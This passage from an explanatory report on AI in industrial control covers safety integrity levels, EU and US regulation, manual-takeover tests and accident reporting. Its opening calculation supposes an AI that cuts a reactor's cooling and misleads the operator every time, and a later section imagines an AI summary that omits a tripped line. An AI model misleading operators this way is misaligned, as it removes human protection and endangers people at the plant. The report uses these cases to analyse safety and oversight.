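Take the invented reactor, which loses its cooling 0.1 times a year and has a target of 0.0001 accidents a year. If the operator fails one time in ten, the trip's probability of failure can be at most

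0.0001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01,

which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the AI that cut the cooling also misleads the operator every time, the operator provides no protection, and the limit becomes

0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001,

on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. An AI assistant outside the safety system can therefore raise the requirement for the safety system by a whole level.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve or relay fails from records of many identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The standards therefore prescribe how engineers develop safety software. Engineers must write down every requirement, trace each part of the program to one, review the code and test it, using stricter methods at higher safety levels.

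A learned model fits this process badly because training examples replace most of the written requirements, and nobody can review millions of learned numbers like lines of code. A correct answer for one set of readings does not guarantee a correct answer for a slightly different set. Each retraining is also a modification, so engineers would have to reassess the model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

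Engineers had a similar problem before machine learning. In the 1990s, the software proposed to replace analogue circuits in nuclear plants was too large to verify mathematically, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by control-system suppliers and other specialists. For some very high-risk systems, engineers enclosed the complex device in a simple logic-based one that they could test completely. The same approach works for AI, and an independent trip is one example.

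The suppliers also propose barring generative AI from autonomous control wherever a failure could have severe consequences, but would allow it if a person makes the final decision. They reason that a generative model can give different outputs for the same input, whereas other machine learning can be deterministic and largely verifiable. This limit is useful for buyers, but a predictable model can still be wrong, and engineers can remove most of the randomness from a language model without making its advice more accurate.

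The standards do not prevent a company from using AI elsewhere in the plant. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller works alongside conventional shutdown systems, so the company doesn't need to claim it as a safeguard. The company should still include the AI's errors among the events that could start an accident.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives engineers two criteria for classifying uses of AI. The first is how close the AI is to the safety function. It may make decisions inside that function, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly, or have no effect on it. The second is whether existing standards are sufficient to assure the AI, extra methods could fill the gaps, or no known methods are adequate. A small model with three inputs might need only existing standards, whereas a large language model would probably fall in the last group. The report contains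 no requirements, so a company can't have a product certified against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples.

### European law

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk systems. An industrial AI system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. It can also qualify if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under EU product law, such as some pressure equipment. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so an AI system that controls a reactor is likely to be high-risk only if it forms part of a regulated product.

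*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the preamble, an AI meant solely for optimisation, automation or user assistance does not have a safety function.

It is unclear how this applies to an AI that adjusts generators to save fuel. The provider could argue that the AI only optimises fuel use. A regulator could reply that a wrong setpoint endangers people whatever the AI's purpose, and the provider could answer that protective relays would act before anyone was in danger. If that argument succeeds, an AI with good independent protection could fall outside the Act, even though such protection sometimes fails.

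| AI used as a safety component in | Main duties apply from | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |
| Pressure equipment, lifts and some other products | 2 August 2028 | AI Act |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for infrastructure and a year later for products. A main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises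 companies not to count on a further extension, because the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, document the system, ensure that it keeps logs, and show that it is accurate and robust. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Companies that use the system must keep its logs and assign competent people to supervise it. Awareness alone may not help much, since Ung's participants had been told that the AI could make mistakes.

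According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers of robots and other machinery will now, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including a duty to report incidents. A camera that stops a robot when it detects a person would clearly be a safety component, but one that only checks for cracked parts usually would not, because the preamble excludes quality control unrelated to safety.

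Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to each type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in time can keep selling identical units. This spares companies from replacing equipment that works, but it also gives vendors a reason not to improve old designs. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that retrains every day, like the one in the Trane buildings, because someone has to decide when daily changes add up to a new design.

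### American rules

The main US rules for preventing chemical accidents are the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety management standard and the Environmental Protection Agency's risk management programme. Both apply to plants that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances, and neither imposes duties specific to AI.

The rules' general duties still cover much of the risk. A company must assess a change to its technology, equipment or procedures before making it, and must update its operators' training. Its hazard analysis must consider human factors and what happens if controls fail. Connecting an AI to a reactor's setpoints should therefore require a written assessment. A later update to the model could go unassessed, because the rules exempt like-for-like replacements and staff may treat the new version as one. Plant staff may not know about the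 update if the vendor installs it remotely.

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for grid companies, whatever technology they use. One rule adopted after the 2003 blackout requires control rooms to have a monitor that warns operators if their alarm software fails. The monitor would warn them if an AI alarm system froze, as FirstEnergy's conventional software did before the blackout, but not if the AI kept running and left a tripped line out of its summary.

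*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by suppliers, notes that such regulations typically bind the companies that own and run equipment, not those that sell it. A grid company can be liable for a model whose training data it has never seen, so it has to obtain the information it needs through its contract. The cybersecurity agencies therefore advise buyers to negotiate for details of every AI feature in a product. The suppliers' paper also reports that the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest.

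### Proving that a plant can run without AI

Most of these rules and recommendations assume that people can take over if the AI fails. One proposal would require companies to prove this by running a unit for 72 hours with its AI switched off. They would define in advance what triggers the switch-off, who may order it and how quickly staff must stabilise the unit. Afterwards, the AI would only give advice at first, before it controlled the unit again.

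For a process like the column at Yokkaichi, the direct cost would be small. One 72-hour test takes up 0.8 per cent of a year, so the plant would lose roughly that share of its annual steam saving. Since not every operator would get a turn, a more useful schedule might have each of five shift teams run the column by hand for 12 hours every three months. That adds up to

5 × 12 × 4 = 240 hours,

or 2.7 per cent of the year.

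A more serious drawback is that the test can be dangerous. Switching from automatic to manual control disturbs the plant, and an inexperienced team could cause the accident that the test was supposed to prevent. A company can reduce this risk by adding staff, choosing a quiet period and keeping every trip active. But easier conditions make the test a poorer measure of how well the team would take over in an emergency.

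A simulator lets operators practise emergencies. The trainer can switch the AI off during a fault and measure how long the team takes to stabilise the plant. That time has to be shorter than the process safety time. A 30-minute target, for example, would be generous for a slow column but useless for a reactor that can run away in two minutes. Accurate simulators are expensive to build, though, and in 2002 only 3 per cent of 107 large automated sites in a British survey had one for training.

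A requirement to be able to run by hand also doesn't suit every plant. If people can't control a process quickly enough, the company should show that it can stop the process safely without the AI. A grid operator can't stop the grid, so it needs a way to keep it running. The case for regular tests is therefore strongest for grid control rooms and for plants like Yokkaichi, where a person takes over if the AI fails.

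### What accident records contain

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, analysed 30 of its reports, published between September 2017 and May 2025, and none of the accidents involved AI. A language model extracted the details and the researchers checked them by hand. Even if the 30 were a random sample of serious chemical accidents, AI could still have played a part in up to 9.5 per cent of such accidents, because

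(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The reports are not a random sample, because the board chooses which accidents to investigate. They can also appear years after the accident, so many describe plants as they were before language models were common. The sample excludes power grids, most factories and anything reported after May 2025.

Wen and colleagues also examined 30 reports on road accidents involving automated vehicles, and in five of them the vehicle's AI had misread or missed something around it. Investigators can find AI errors when they know that AI was in use. They usually know this for road accidents, because the US road-safety regulator requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if automated driving was in use shortly beforehand, whatever the cause.

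The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* covers 325 accidents up to the end of 2012 from ARIA, the French database of industrial accidents. These accidents involved conventional automation and the people supervising it, not modern AI.

| Main problem | Accidents |
|---|---|
| An operator missed, misunderstood or mishandled information from the control system | 173 |
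| A hardware or software component malfunctioned | 102 |
| Automation was missing or incomplete | 50 |

The first row seems to blame operators for more than half of the accidents, but many of them could not have known what was happening. About half of the 173 errors were failures to perceive something, and in nearly 80 per cent of those the necessary information was unavailable. That is roughly

173 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 69 accidents

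in which a display or sensor had failed, or nobody had arranged for the control room to receive the reading. If an AI summary left out an important reading, investigators could record that as an operator's error too.

More than half of the component failures left the system running but behaving wrongly. In 2012, for example, dimethyl ether, a flammable gas, leaked from a hose at a cosmetics plant. The gas concentration exceeded the detectors' range, and the electronic cards that processed the signal registered this as a sensor fault, so no alarm sounded. The manufacturer had found the flaw in 2008 and developed a fix, but the plant still had some of the old cards. An AI would make the same mistake if it attributed a real high temperature to a faulty thermometer.

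The review can't show how dangerous automation is, because the database records accidents but not how many plants ran safely. The yearly number of these accidents tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012, but the ministry suggests the spread of automated control might explain this. Chemical companies account for 54 per cent of the accidents in which automation or its supervision failed, partly because France has many chemical sites and the authorities watch the most hazardous ones closely. Accidents that automation prevented are also missing, although there were probably some, judging by the 50 cases in the last row.

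### Why an AI error could go unrecorded

A US chemical company must notify the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours if a release kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. The notification covers what escaped and how much harm it did, but not what software was running. Grid companies have to report events such as large losses of supply or a control room losing its monitoring. If an operator follows a wrong AI recommendation and recovers before customers lose power, the company may have nothing to report.

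The EU's AI Act comes closer to what is needed by requiring a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its high-risk AI. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, and less time for deaths and serious infrastructure failures. This duty can have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. It also covers infrastructure failures only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", and lawyers could argue about whether a blackout that ends the next morning qualifies.

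A bigger weakness is that somebody has to suspect the AI first. In the hypothetical reactor accident, an investigator might find a closed coolant valve, an alarm and an operator who responded too late. Without a log of the AI's setpoints and advice, operator error would be the obvious conclusion. People can also wrongly blame AI, as early news reports did when they said a robot at the South Korean pepper plant had killed a man after mistaking him for a box.

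Accident reports also leave out the errors that safeguards caught, which limits what the clean record at Yokkaichi can show. If companies also had to report trips that occurred while an AI was in control, a bad model could be identified long before it hurt anyone.

A calculation shows how much missed attributions matter. Suppose AI has directly controlled 200 hazardous units for two years each, a total of 400 unit-years, and no accident report mentions it. If investigators always recognised an AI's contribution, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to

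3 ÷ 400 = 0.0075 accidents a year for each unit.

If they recognised only one case in five, it would allow

3 ÷ (400 × 0.2) = 0.0375 a year,

or one accident every 27 years. That is 375 times the rate of 0.0001 at which the British table of tolerable risks begins. All these inputs are invented, and a real estimate would require a register of the plants that use AI.

Regulators could learn much more by copying the American rule for automated vehicles, which requires manufacturers to report crashes that happen with the automation on, whether or not it was to blame. An industrial accident form would also need to record whether an AI was setting values or advising staff, which version was running, and where the company has stored its log.
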